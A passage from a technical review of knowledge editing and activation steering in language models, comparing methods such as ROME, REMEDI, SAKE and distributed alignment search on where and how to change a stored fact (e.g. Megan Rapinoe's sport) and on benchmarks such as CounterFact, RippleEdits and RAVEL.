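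A successful edit also doesn't show where the model stores something. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a search, at each of 24 randomly chosen attention heads, for the intervention that would make a model most truthful. Five of the heads worked as well as those picked by localisation, although a classifier could not read truthfulness well from any of the five.

### One layer for every fact

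If tracing can't identify the best layer for each fact, an editor might have to try every layer for each edit. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tested whether one fixed layer would work well enough. They used a revised version of ROME to edit each fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, then compared the best layer for each fact with the layer that was best on average.

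On CounterFact, editing at the fixed layer succeeded on 98.7 percent of direct prompts in GPT-2 XL, 99.95 percent in Llama 2 and 100 percent in Gemma 3. Choosing the best layer for each fact gave 100 percent in all three. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, where the fixed layer scored 83 percent in GPT-2 XL, the best layer per fact scored 89 percent, and the layer chosen by causal tracing scored only 69 percent. The per-fact figures are an upper limit that no editor could reach in practice, because the researchers picked each layer after seeing the result.

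Datta and colleagues also found that a layer chosen on one set of facts works well on facts outside that set. An editor can therefore choose the layer for the Rapinoe edit using facts about other athletes. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) instead edits the layer whose MLP responds most strongly to the particular fact, together with its two neighbouring layers. On CounterFact, a fixed layer already does so well on the direct prompt that choosing layers for each fact can improve the result only slightly.

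### What happens when researchers try every layer

The best layer to edit depends on the task and on the token. REMEDI, the method of Hernandez and colleagues, adds a learned vector to the hidden state at the last token of a name. They trained a separate editor for each of GPT-J's 28 layers and tested each editor on 1,000 held-out records. For overwriting facts about well-known subjects, early layers consistently scored higher than later ones on a combined measure of efficacy, consistency, fluency and essence, and the researchers chose layer 1. For giving an occupation to someone identified only as "Anita" or "Dennis", the measure combined only accuracy and fluency. Scores were nearly the same across the early and middle layers, and the researchers chose layer 12.

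They suggest that an edit has to come early to override what the model learned in training. GPT-J has no stored occupation for "Anita", so nothing competes with the new fact. For Rapinoe, the MLP blocks begin adding soccer-related information within the first few layers. An edit at layer 1 changes the input to those blocks, whereas an edit at layer 12 comes after some of them have run, and later tokens can still read the unedited states from the layers below.

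Suppression also seems to work best fairly early. Turani and colleagues' method, GUARD-IT, rotates hidden states away from the content it should suppress. They tried ten strengths at different layers of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B. At the lowest strength, edits at layers 1 to 4 scored between 0.52 and 0.67 on a measure that combines forgetting with general ability, while edits at layers 9 to 14 scored between 0.13 and 0.39. But edits at layers 1 and 2 soon garbled the text as the strength increased. At twice the lowest strength, edits at layers 4 and 7 scored 0.65 and 0.66 and kept the text acceptably fluent, so the researchers chose layer 4, a quarter of the way up.

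They then used the same fraction in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 without repeating the sweep. After the edit, Gemma showed about as little knowledge of the data as a model that had never seen it, but Qwen showed noticeably more. Turani and colleagues suspect that they didn't try high enough strengths, but without a sweep on Qwen, the choice of layer could equally be the cause.

The choice of token matters both when building a steering vector and when applying it. Turani and colleagues found that a vector built by averaging hidden states over all the tokens of a text caused more forgetting at low strengths. A vector built from the last token alone needed more strength but kept the model's output fluent over a wider range of strengths.

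The pattern reverses for edits at the final token of the prompt. Scialanga and colleagues' method, SAKE, edits that token at the last layer. Cao and colleagues used a related method, MEGA, to test 120 CounterFact edits at the same token in other layers of GPT-2 XL. Single-layer edits at layers 0, 5, 10 and 15 gave the new answer in one case out of 120, whichever part of the layer they changed. Editing the residual stream just after attention succeeded in 2.5 percent of cases at layer 20, about 18 percent at layer 25 and 63 percent at layer 30. At the last layer, SAKE succeeded in 99 percent.

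This is roughly what the account of recall predicts. In the early layers, the final token has not yet received the sport from the name, so there is little to replace, and attention can still bring in "soccer" in later layers. Early edits may also fail for a simpler reason. MEGA learns its edit from the difference between states that precede the old answer and states that precede the new one, and these may be almost identical at early layers. A different early edit at this token might therefore still work.

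### Where a finished edit takes effect

Cao and colleagues chose MEGA's layers by studying edits that had already succeeded. They took GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, edited them with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning or a prompt with examples, and measured how much each attention or MLP block raised the log-probability of an answer y:

C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

Here h is the residual stream before the block and c is what the block adds. They subtracted the unedited model's score and averaged the differences over about fifty successful edits per method. Attention blocks in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while attention and MLP blocks together suppressed the old one. MLP blocks promoted the new answer modestly in Llama 2 and hardly at all in GPT-2 XL.

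These results are compatible with an early edit at the name, because Cao and colleagues measured contributions only at the last token. ROME changes an MLP block at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL and layer 5 of Llama 2. If that change alters the information the model retrieves at the name, attention should carry the altered information to the last token some layers later, and the measurement would show attention promoting "tennis". The scores show where the new answer reaches the last token, which need not be the right place to edit.

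Cao and colleagues' own sweep only partly supports using attribution to choose layers. When they steered attention outputs alone, steering layers 20 to 36 succeeded on 86 percent of direct prompts and steering layers 31 to 47 on about 22 percent, which fits the finding that attention promotes the answer before the very end. Steering MLP outputs alone almost never worked. But with their main variant, which steers the residual stream just after attention, layers 31 to 47 and layers 15 to 40 had the same average score of 0.958. Steering only the last layer, which they call a heuristic choice, scored 0.93. Once an edit reaches the late layers, its exact position seems to matter little on CounterFact.

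### Changing what is recalled and changing what is said

A simple way to reconcile these results is that an early edit at the name changes what the model recalls, and a late edit at the final token changes what it says. Let s be the hidden state at the name and F_q the rest of the computation for a question q. Without an edit, the answer comes from F_q(s). The two edits give

early: F_q(s + δ)

late: m(F_q(s))

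where δ is the added vector and m is the map applied at the end. The early edit affects every question about Rapinoe. The late edit changes only the result of the current question, after the model has worked it out from the old fact.

After an early edit, a model asked for the governing body of Rapinoe's sport should work from tennis and answer the International Tennis Federation. By the time of a late edit, the model has already arrived at FIFA, so the edit succeeds only if m also turns FIFA into the tennis federation. A late edit should have less trouble with indirect descriptions and questions about her birthplace, both of which cause problems for an edit at the name.

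The table compares ROME, which edits at the name, with SAKE. Each cell gives two figures for the percentage correct on popular subjects from RippleEdits, the first reported by Scialanga and colleagues and the second by Cao and colleagues.

| Test | ROME, GPT-2 XL | SAKE, GPT-2 XL | ROME, Llama 2 | SAKE, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step question | 39 / 22 | 50 / 60 | 28 / 20 | 44 / 13 |
| Indirect description | 17 / 0 | 33 / 35 | 8 / 4 | 28 / 24 |
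| Nickname or other alias | 52 / 53 | 55 / 70 | 48 / 73 | 53 / 63 |
| Other facts about the subject | 39 / 27 | 58 / 38 | 30 / 53 | 57 / 48 |

The prediction about indirect descriptions holds in all four comparisons, but the prediction about two-step questions fails in three. SAKE has an advantage on two-step questions because its training prompts include consequences of the edit, so m can learn to turn FIFA into the tennis federation directly. When Scialanga and colleagues gave ten such prompts to MEMIT, which also edits at the name, GPT-2 XL answered only 21 percent of two-step questions correctly and Llama 2 only 17 percent. But MEMIT had to store the prompts as separate facts about the same person, and these may have interfered with one another. SAKE also does better on other facts about the subject in three of the four comparisons, though its gate may be the reason.

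*STEAM* (Jeong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers another reason why edits at the name do poorly on two-step questions. Jeong and colleagues found that methods such as ROME often encode the new fact in a part of the representation space away from the model's existing knowledge, where it bypasses the usual reasoning. These methods search for a vector that makes "tennis" likely, which need not resemble the representation of a real tennis player, so the edit may change what the model says without properly changing what it recalls. When Jeong and colleagues pulled the vector towards representations that the model already associates with the new answer, the model reasoned better with the edited facts.

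The two kinds of edit should also behave differently in long text. An edited name stays in the context, and the model can use it in every later sentence, provided the hook acts again whenever the name reappears. In an example from Hernandez and colleagues, an edit at layer 1 changed the mathematician Leonhard Euler's field to opera. GPT-J then generated text describing him as a composer born in Venice. The text was coherent, but it included a new birthplace that the edit hadn't specified.

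A late edit applied only at the end of the prompt can directly change only the next token. The text might begin by calling Rapinoe a tennis player, and that sentence would influence what follows, but the model would still associate her name with soccer. If the hook runs on every new token, the model may write "tennis" even in sentences about her childhood. Neither Scialanga and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues scored long text, so these predictions remain untested. A fair test would use the same training prompts and the same gate at both sites.

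### How to run a layer sweep

The best layer varies so much that an editor has to find it by experiment for each new model and method. A workable procedure has six steps.

1. **Divide the data by subject.** One set of people serves to build the steering vectors, a second to choose the layer, strength and gate threshold, and a third for the final test. For the Rapinoe edit, the first two can consist of other athletes given new sports. Her own prompts belong in the final test, except for any needed to build her vector.
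2. **Fix the token and try layers across the whole depth.** Every third or fourth layer is enough at first, plus the first and last. The vector needs recomputing at each layer, since a direction that means "tennis" at layer 5 may mean something else at layer 25.
3. **Try several strengths at each layer.** A single strength can make a good layer look useless or destructive. Turani and colleagues scale their vector to the typical length of the hidden states, which makes strengths easier to compare.
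4. **Score more than the direct prompt.** Many layers reach nearly 100 percent on it. The sweep should use the whole test sheet, including some biographies, and force the gate open on a few unrelated prompts.
5. **Set minimum standards before choosing.** An editor might reject every setting that harms fluency or other facts too much, and then take the one that does best on paraphrases and two-step questions. A second, finer sweep around that layer shows whether its neighbours work too. If they don't, the result may be luck.
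6. **Run the final test once.** The comparison should include the unedited model, the new fact in the prompt, and a random vector of the same length at the chosen layer.

The second set must be large enough to show differences in success rate between layers. When the success rate is near 50 percent, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way with 120 edits and about 3 with 1,000. On 120 edits, the difference between 99 and 100 percent is a single fact.

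Published sweeps often don't separate the data used to choose a setting from the data used to test it. Cao and colleagues report the best window for each dataset from the same 120 edits on which they tested it. Hernandez and colleagues took their 1,000 sweep records from the held-out set that also supplied their final test, and Turani and colleagues chose their layer on one of the benchmark splits they report. This probably inflates the reported scores only slightly when one layer is far ahead, because there are only a few dozen settings to choose from. The inflation matters more when several layers or windows are nearly tied, as MEGA's late windows are.

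## Changing a fact in the representation of the name

Editing the hidden state over a name requires a vector that represents the new fact. One option is the difference between the average states over tennis players' names and soccer players' names, but this takes two lists of athletes, and the work must be repeated for every new attribute. REMEDI, a method from Hernandez and colleagues, instead computes the vector from a sentence that states the fact. REMEDI is trained once, on thousands of facts, and can then be applied to names and attributes outside the training data.

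### How REMEDI builds the vector

REMEDI replaces the hidden state at the last token of the name with

z = h_entity + W h_attr + b

Here h_entity is the state the model has computed for the name. To get h_attr, the model reads a sentence such as "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of tennis", and REMEDI averages the hidden states over the words after the name. REMEDI learns the matrix W and the constant vector b in training. The method is activation steering with W h_attr + b as the steering vector, computed separately for each edit. REMEDI uses W because the state for words about tennis may not resemble the state for a person who plays it.

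An obvious way to find W would be to train a classifier that tells, from h_entity and h_attr, whether the person has the attribute. Hernandez and colleagues decided against this, because a classifier can pick up information that has no influence on what the model writes. They trained W and b through the model instead. They put z in place, let the model finish the prompt, and adjusted W and b according to the result, while the model's own weights stayed fixed. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

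L = L_tgt + λ₁ L_prior + λ₂ L_KL

L_tgt = −log p(tennis | z)

L_prior = log p(soccer | z)

L_KL = Σ D_KL( p(· | z) ‖ p(·) ), summed over the tokens between the name and the answer

The first term falls as "tennis" becomes more likely. The second falls as "soccer" becomes less likely, which matters for famous subjects because the old association is strong. The third compares the edited and unedited models' next-word predictions at the words in between, such as "plays the sport of". Without it, training could produce a vector that makes the model write "tennis" after every word. For facts about well-known subjects, the researchers set λ₁ to 1 and λ₂ to 10.

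None of these terms directly penalizes changes to other facts about Rapinoe. If the vector also changes her birthplace, that does not increase the training loss as long as the words between her name and her sport stay equally predictable.

Once W and b are fixed, the Rapinoe edit in GPT-J takes four steps:

1. The model reads "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of tennis", and REMEDI averages the layer-1 states over "plays the sport of tennis".
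2. It multiplies the average by W and adds b.
3. The model reads the real prompt, "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of". At layer 1, a hook adds the vector to the state at the last token of her name.
4. The remaining layers run as usual, with the altered state as their input.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits like this succeed because they change a stage the computation has to pass through, no matter where the model stores the fact.

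In edits to famous subjects, the added vector was substantially longer than the state of the name, and the edited state was sometimes more than twice as long as the original. Hernandez and colleagues think the vector may need this length for attention heads in later layers to attend to it. The length could also do damage, because layers rescale their inputs, and a longer added vector reduces the share of the rescaled state that comes from the original state of Rapinoe's name.

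### Results on CounterFact

Hernandez and colleagues trained REMEDI on 5,000 CounterFact records and tested it on another 5,000. The table gives their results for GPT-J, alongside those of two baselines that change only the text and two methods that change the weights.

| Method | Efficacy | Specificity | Consistency | Fluency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact stated in the prompt | 80.2 | 100 | 21.6 | 591.4 | 40.5 |
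| Name replaced by one that has the attribute | 79.9 | 100 | 33.0 | 613.3 | 7.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100 | 33.6 | 598.8 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 381.3 | 28.6 |
| ROME | 100 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 620.1 | 27.0 |

REMEDI made GPT-J prefer the new answer far more often than the prompt did. About a third of the test records used attributes REMEDI had not been trained on, and its efficacy was 95.5 percent on those and 99.5 percent on the rest. In GPT-2 XL and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, REMEDI's efficacy was 97 and 98 percent, respectively, while the prompt's was 84 percent in both.

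ROME did better than REMEDI on every measure except specificity, where the comparison is uneven. REMEDI's hook acts only on the chosen name, so on prompts about Alex Morgan the researchers are scoring an unedited model, as they are for the two text baselines. ROME changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so its specificity score of 79.1 measures interference between subjects.

Prompts that mention both players would be a harder test of REMEDI. In "Megan Rapinoe and her teammate Alex Morgan both play", the altered state for Rapinoe stays in the context, and the model can attend to it when processing Morgan's name. Hernandez and colleagues don't report such a test. Specificity also depends on how the software finds the name. A hook that matches "Rapinoe" would also edit the representation of Megan's twin sister Rachael, who played soccer too, and one that matches only the full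 name would miss every later "she".

Some edits went badly wrong. After an edit that made the footballer Viktor Klonaridis a quarterback, GPT-J wrote the word "quarterback" over and over. After an edit that changed Wiener schnitzel's country to Japan, the model described it as a Japanese anime series instead of a food.

### When a prompt would do

REMEDI can also reinforce information already in the prompt. In the occupation test from the Anita example, GPT-J was right 55 percent of the time when given only a biographical sentence. When Hernandez and colleagues also computed h_attr from that sentence and added the resulting vector to the name's representation, accuracy rose to 71 percent. The edit added no new information, so some of GPT-J's errors must have come from failing to use information in the prompt. When the prompt contained no biography, the edit raised accuracy from 5 to 66 percent,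 so the vector can supply most of the information in the sentence.

The benefit nearly vanished in Llama 2 13B, a better model, which got 71 percent right from the biography alone and 72 percent with REMEDI. Hernandez and colleagues write that their example prompts mostly worked in GPT-4 without any edit. They expect stronger models to fail in subtler ways on more complicated prompts, but they did not test REMEDI on such cases. The GPT-J figures therefore show that a vector at the name can control what a model writes about a person, but they are poor evidence that anyone using a current model needs one.

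Prompts may remain least effective for famous people. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model whose makers searched its training text for mentions of each subject. They prompted it with pairs of sentences such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and checked whether it answered "Rome". This worked less often when the subject and its true answer had frequently appeared together in training. Rapinoe and soccer are such a pair. But the model was small and had no instruction to accept the first sentence, so the pattern may be much weaker in an assistant.

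REMEDI also requires training examples, which prompting doesn't. Each example needs a prompt, a name, an attribute and a target word, and the examples have to resemble the intended edits. Collecting thousands of them is a lot of work for someone who wants to change one fact.

### Euler in Venice

After the opera edit, GPT-J wrote that Leonhard Euler was born in Venice and studied at the Accademia di Santa Cecilia in Rome. Hernandez and colleagues see some merit in this because, although Euler loses part of his identity, the text reflects the fact that opera has more to do with Italy than with Switzerland. Elsewhere, they list a similar change as a failure. When they edited the television series *My Name Is Earl* to have appeared on CBS, GPT-J dated it to 1972 and 1973, about thirty years too early. In both texts, the model added new details to go with the new fact.

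One test is to count such a change as an error if the old fact could still be true. By this rule, the edit should remove Rapinoe's World Cup goal but keep her birthplace, even if tennis players more often come from somewhere else. Moving Euler from Basel to Venice is then a mistake, since an opera composer can come from Basel, and so are the dates of the series. But a novelist who wants a convincing composer called Euler might prefer Venice. The editor has to choose, and REMEDI has no setting for this choice because its training loss doesn't distinguish consequences from associations.

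The essence scores are hard to interpret for the same reason. REMEDI scored 24.8 and the prompt 40.5, but this gap overstates the unwanted loss of identity. The prompt failed to establish the new fact about a fifth of the time, and a failed edit raises the score because it leaves the subject unchanged. Some of REMEDI's loss is also legitimate, since a model should stop crediting theorems to a mathematician who has been changed into a composer. ROME, whose edits nearly always succeeded, scored 27.0, only slightly higher than REMEDI.

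### Olives made of metal

To measure correlated changes more directly, Hernandez and colleagues edited common nouns instead of names. They used a dataset in which thirty people had listed the typical features of each of 541 things, such as olives and aeroplanes. From these lists they estimated how often two features go together. For example, things made of metal tend to be shiny. They added one feature to a noun that lacked it, and recorded how the model's probabilities changed for features that go with the new one, for the noun's original features and for random features.

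Adding a feature with REMEDI raised the probability of related features by 7.1 percentage points on average. Stating the feature in the prompt ("An olive is made of metal") raised it by 0.4 points. The probability of random features hardly changed under either method. Under REMEDI, the probability of original features rose by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6 because some rose and others fell. The researchers suggest that the features that became less likely conflicted with the added one, as "edible" does with "made of metal".

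The edit also raised the correlation between the model's probabilities and the human judgements from 0.11 to 0.29 for related features, and lowered it from 0.26 to 0.19 for original features. In the model's predictions, the edited olive was therefore somewhat more like a metal object and somewhat less like an ordinary olive.

The first of these results is less surprising than it looks, because for each pair of related features, REMEDI was trained to insert one so that the model would predict the other. The test pairs were new, so REMEDI had learned something general about which features go together. But the experiment can't show that an edit trained only to insert a single fact would also make the model predict related features.

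Hernandez and colleagues also checked whether REMEDI's vectors match how GPT-J itself represents facts. If GPT-J encodes London Bridge as being in London, its unedited state for the bridge should lie closer to REMEDI's vector for "located in London" than to the one for "located in Arizona". Where a state lay closer to the vector for the false fact, they predicted that the model would answer wrongly. These predictions correlated with the model's actual errors at 0.26, where 1 is perfect, so the vectors are only loosely related to the model's own encoding.

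### Swapping one attribute between two names

To change Rapinoe's sport without changing her birthplace, an editor has to find the part of the hidden state at her name that encodes the sport and change only that part. Researchers look for such parts with interchange interventions. The model reads a base prompt, "Paris is in the continent of", and a source prompt, "Tokyo is a large city". The experimenter replaces part of the hidden state at "Paris" with the same part of the state at "Tokyo", then lets the model finish the base prompt. If it now answers "Asia", the copied part encodes the continent. The experimenter then makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French", that part doesn't encode the language.

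The part to copy is usually a subspace, which means all combinations of a chosen set of directions. If the rows of a matrix R are those directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the edited state is

h_base + RᵀR (h_source − h_base)

Multiplying a state by RᵀR keeps the part that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. For Rapinoe, the source could be Serena Williams. Copying Williams's entire state would make the model write about Williams, much as the baseline that replaces the name does. Copying only the "sport" subspace should make it describe Rapinoe as a tennis player. Unlike REMEDI, this method inserts values that the model itself computed for a real person, so the edited state is less likely to differ from those that normally occur in the model.

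*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark that measures how well such swaps change one attribute without changing others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to the source's value. The Iso score, for isolation, is the share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged. The Disentangle score is the average of the two.

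They compared several ways of finding the subspace in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, always at the last token of the name. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns R by gradient descent so that swaps produce the source's answer. They also introduced multi-task DAS (MDAS), which adds the term missing from REMEDI's loss, a penalty for swaps that change the answer about any other attribute. The table gives the Cause score and then the Iso score, in percent, for cities and laureates not seen in training.

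| Attribute | DAS | MDAS |
|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 86 / 67 | 69 / 92 |
| City: country | 84 / 30 | 66 / 83 |
| City: language | 74 / 36 | 52 / 86 |
| Laureate: field | 73 / 80 | 58 / 87 |
| Laureate: country of birth | 25 / 81 | 28 / 89 |
| Laureate: birth year | 2 / 73 | 2 / 85 |

With DAS, changing a city's country worked 84 percent of the time but preserved the city's other attributes only 30 percent of the time. MDAS preserved them 83 percent of the time, but the change worked only two-thirds of the time.

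The results for people vary even more. MDAS could change the field of an unfamiliar laureate in 58 percent of cases and the birth year in 2 percent. When the laureates had been in the training data and only the wording of the question was new, success on birth year rose to 12 percent and on country of birth from 28 to 73 percent. A simple classifier that read birth years from the hidden states was almost perfect on laureates it had trained on, but right only 1 percent of the time on new ones. The model may store each person's birth year separately, with no general "birth year" subspace to find. Rapinoe's sport should behave more like a laureate's field, which takes only seven values in the dataset.

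### Country and language

Country and language were among the hardest pairs of city attributes to separate. With every supervised method that Huang and colleagues tried, even MDAS, editing the subspace found for one attribute also changed the other. The methods also failed to separate latitude from longitude, but language and continent could be separated.

It isn't clear that a city's country and language ought to separate. *SAEBench* (2025), which reuses the test, describes the goal as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the city's language. The same question arose with Euler's birthplace, but here two benchmarks score the result in opposite ways. If an edit moves Rome to France and the model then says Romans speak French, RippleEdits counts this as a correct consequence, while RAVEL would count it as a failure of isolation. A low Iso score for country may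 therefore partly reflect sensible inference. If the model works out a city's language from its country in later layers, no choice of subspace at the name could change one and keep the other. The score would be the same if the directions for country and language overlapped, and the benchmark can't distinguish these explanations.

How well attributes separate also depends on the layer. For the "country" subspace in Llama 2, the Iso score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, and the best overall separation came at layer 16. REMEDI edits famous subjects much earlier, at layer 1. If attributes separate only in the middle layers, editing this early may help explain why its edits also change birthplaces and dates.

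Results on newer models are much the same. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeats the city test on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Half its prompts are about the swapped attribute and half are about a different one, so a method that always changes the answer, or never does, scores around 50 percent. At the best layer, DAS scored 85 and 83 percent for continent, 70 in both models for language, and 67 and 64 for country. Copying the whole state scored 57 and 53 for country. Continent is therefore fairly easy to isolate, but for country DAS does only modestly better than copying the whole state.

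In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) used MDAS to learn a "language" subspace in Llama 3.1 8B, and only 14.3 percent of held-out swaps succeeded. They counted a swap as successful only if it had the right effect on every attribute in the hypothesis, and this strict definition may account for some of the gap between their figure and MIB's. They then grouped the cities by whether swaps between them worked. Swaps succeeded about 98 percent of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, and mostly failed elsewhere. But the swaps within these groups should change nothing, because the cities already share a language. Swaps rarely turned a French-speaking city into a Japanese-speaking one. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS achieved isolation by collapsing the attribute it was meant to isolate.

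### Newer ways to find the edit

All these methods act on a token that the experimenter picks in advance. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose the token. It takes a description such as "the country of a city" and the model's hidden states for both prompts, then selects the tokens and constructs the subspace. On Llama 3 8B, this raised the average Disentangle score from 76.0 for MDAS to 84.7. For cities, Cause rose from 56 to 71 percent and Iso from 78 to 94 percent. Scores for Nobel laureates, the category closest to Rapinoe, barely improved.

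One version of the network read the attribute from the last token of the source's name and usually wrote it to the second-to-last token of the other name, at least for names of three tokens. In the deeper layers, it sometimes wrote to punctuation. Someone who always edits the last token may therefore miss a better site. Sun and colleagues are wary of their own result, however, because a powerful enough search can learn to insert the right answer instead of finding where the model stores it.

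They also hid the question in the base prompt from the network. Otherwise, the network could have learned to intervene only when the question concerned the target attribute, and scored well on isolation without isolating anything. Someone studying the model has to rule out this shortcut, but someone who only wants the edit to work can use it to control when the edit applies.

An editor can also change a single fact without a training set. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes a search for one vector that makes a chosen answer likely when added at a site associated with the person. The search penalises changes to a few unrelated facts, which provides some of the protection that REMEDI lacks, but only for the facts the editor lists. The paper demonstrates only one edit, which changes the name the model gives for Barack Obama's spouse, so the method's success rate is unknown.

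Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, come closer to a general replacement for REMEDI. Their method learns a subspace from swaps, as DAS does, but it needs neither correct answers nor matched pairs of prompts. The experimenter writes down the possible answers, for example a list of sports, together with a rule for what a swap should do. The model's own probabilities over that list then supply the training targets. If q(s) and q(b) are those probabilities for the source and base prompts, one such rule is

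target = γ q(s) + (1 − γ) q(b)

where γ is 1 if the base prompt asks about the attribute and 0 if it asks about something else. The second case trains the subspace to leave other answers alone.

Because the list of answers is fixed, the experimenter can also request an answer directly, for example by putting all the probability on "tennis". The method then computes the edit without a tennis player to copy from. After training for both purposes, it produced the requested answer in 94.8 percent of held-out cases. It found subspaces about as well as supervised training with the same amount of data. The requested answers all come from a list drawn up beforehand, so they are much easier to produce than a whole biography, where a changed birthplace can appear in any sentence.

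## Changing the state that produces the answer

An editor can change the hidden state at the last token of the prompt instead of the name's representation. After "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of", the last token's state makes "soccer" likely. The editor needs a rule that turns that state into one that makes "tennis" likely, however the question is worded.

### Constant shifts and fitted maps

The simplest rule adds the same vector every time. The editor collects one set of states from prompts where the model is about to answer "soccer" (the source) and another from prompts where it is about to answer "tennis" (the target). The edit adds the difference between their averages:

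h → h + (μₜ − μₛ)

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes contrastive activation addition, a common way to steer a model's behaviour with a fixed vector, in the same terms. Its own method replaces that vector with a learned transformation guided by a written description. The paper tests this method on personas, truthfulness and concepts, but not on replacing stored facts.

A constant shift puts the average in the right place but leaves the states as spread out as before. If different wordings produce widely scattered source states, some of them will land far from any state that makes the model answer "tennis". SAKE, the method of Scialanga and colleagues, corrects the spread as well. It replaces h with

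m(h) = Ah + b

A = Σₛ^(−1/2) (Σₛ^(1/2) Σₜ Σₛ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σₛ^(−1/2)

b = μₜ − Aμₛ

Σₛ and Σₜ are the covariance matrices of the two sets. They record how much the states vary in each direction and which directions vary together. The formula comes from optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, and it gives the most efficient map if both sets follow a normal distribution. *Representation Surgery* (2024) had already derived such a map for steering, and noted that matching only the averages leaves the covariances unchanged. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that when the two covariances are equal, A is the identity matrix and the map reduces to a constant shift.

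The difference is easy to see if a state is a single number. Suppose the source states have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the target states have a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1. Then A is 1/2 and b is −3 − 0.5 × 10, so

m(h) = 0.5h − 8

A source state of 12 is one standard deviation above the source mean. The map sends it to −2, one standard deviation above the target mean. A constant shift subtracts 13 and gives −1, two standard deviations above the target mean. The shift's error grows for unusual wordings. A source state of 16 goes to 0 under the map but to 3 under the shift, which is six standard deviations above the target mean.

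The map is harder to fit in a real model because there are few states to estimate it from. A hidden state in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so each covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which SAKE estimates from a few hundred states at most. To make this workable, the software adds a small constant λ to the diagonal of each matrix. In directions where neither set of states varies, both matrices then contain only λ, so the map shifts every state by the same amount.

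### How SAKE makes an edit

The Rapinoe edit would take five steps.

1. A language model such as GPT-4 writes about 100 paraphrases of the prompt, each ending just before the sport. It can also write prompts about consequences of the edit, such as "The world governing body of Megan Rapinoe's sport is". A human expert could write them all instead.
2. The unedited model reads each prompt, and SAKE saves the last layer's state at the last token. These are source states.
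3. The model reads each prompt again, this time after an instruction not to mention soccer and to repeat the sentence with "tennis" at the end. These are target states. For a consequence, the added text leads to the implied answer, here the International Tennis Federation.
4. SAKE computes A and b from the two sets.
5. When a user's prompt is close enough to the training prompts, a hook replaces h with m(h), and the model picks its next word from the result.

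SAKE records how an instruction changes the model's final state and reproduces that change when the instruction is absent. If the model doesn't follow the instruction during recording, the recorded state leads to the wrong word.

The procedure took roughly a minute per edit on a laptop. SAKE also works with fewer paraphrases. With 50, it gave the new answer on 92 percent of direct prompts and 84 percent of new paraphrases in a test on 150 edits.

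### What the fitted map adds

Scialanga and colleagues compared SAKE with two kinds of constant shift on the first 2,000 CounterFact edits. One shift is the difference between a single pair of prompts, and the other is the difference between the averages that SAKE uses. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model produced the new answer.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, direct prompt | GPT-2 XL, paraphrases | Llama 2 7B, direct prompt | Llama 2 7B, paraphrases |
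|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from one pair of prompts | 85.00 | 29.78 | 90.10 | 33.65 |
| Shift between two averages | 85.05 | 35.45 | 91.05 | 40.73 |
| SAKE | 97.00 | 84.85 | 97.70 | 82.03 |
| ROME | 99.55 | 73.70 | 99.95 | 68.20 |

Averaging over many paraphrases raised generality by only 6 or 7 points. Also matching the covariances raised it by another 49 points in GPT-2 XL and 41 in Llama 2. So on this test, most of SAKE's advantage comes from the fitted map.

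The map helps much less with the consequences of an edit. On popular subjects from RippleEdits, it raised the score on two-step questions from 21 to 44 percent in Llama 2, but only from 48 to 50 percent in GPT-2 XL.

SAKE kept the new answer far more often than ROME on two kinds of prompt in which a user disputes it. Across 150 edits in GPT-2 XL, SAKE kept the new answer on 98.67 percent of each kind, while ROME kept it on 33.33 percent of the first kind and 14 percent of the second. In Llama 2, SAKE kept it on 92 percent of the first kind and 98.67 percent of the second, while ROME kept it on 1.33 and 23.33 percent.

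These figures probably overstate how robust the edit is, because a model can pass by copying the new answer from the doubt prompt. The shift from one pair of prompts kept the new answer on more than 80 percent of doubt prompts in both models, but produced it on only about a third of ordinary paraphrases.

### The threshold

SAKE's gate measures how far a new prompt is from the average of the training prompts:

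apply m if ‖e − c‖ < ε

Here e is a vector that represents the new prompt, c is the average of such vectors over the training prompts, and ε is the threshold. The vectors can be the edited model's own hidden states, or they can come from a separate embedding model, as in the CounterFact test of thresholds.

A higher threshold applies the edit to more paraphrases, but also to more prompts about other athletes. Suppose a paraphrase about Rapinoe's sport is at distance 5, a prompt about Alex Morgan's sport at 6, and the question about the author of *One Life* at 7. A threshold of 5.5 edits the paraphrase and leaves the answer about Morgan unchanged, but misses the author question. Raising it to 7.5 catches the author question but also changes Morgan's sport to tennis. No threshold gets all three right, because the prompt about Morgan is worded more like the training prompts than the author question,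 which describes Rapinoe indirectly.

Scialanga and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied the threshold on 150 CounterFact edits. They chose a threshold of 6.75 for CounterFact, and GPT-2 XL then scored almost equally on generality (84.85) and specificity (84.52). For RippleEdits they used lower thresholds, 5.5 for GPT-2 XL and 5.3 for Llama 2.

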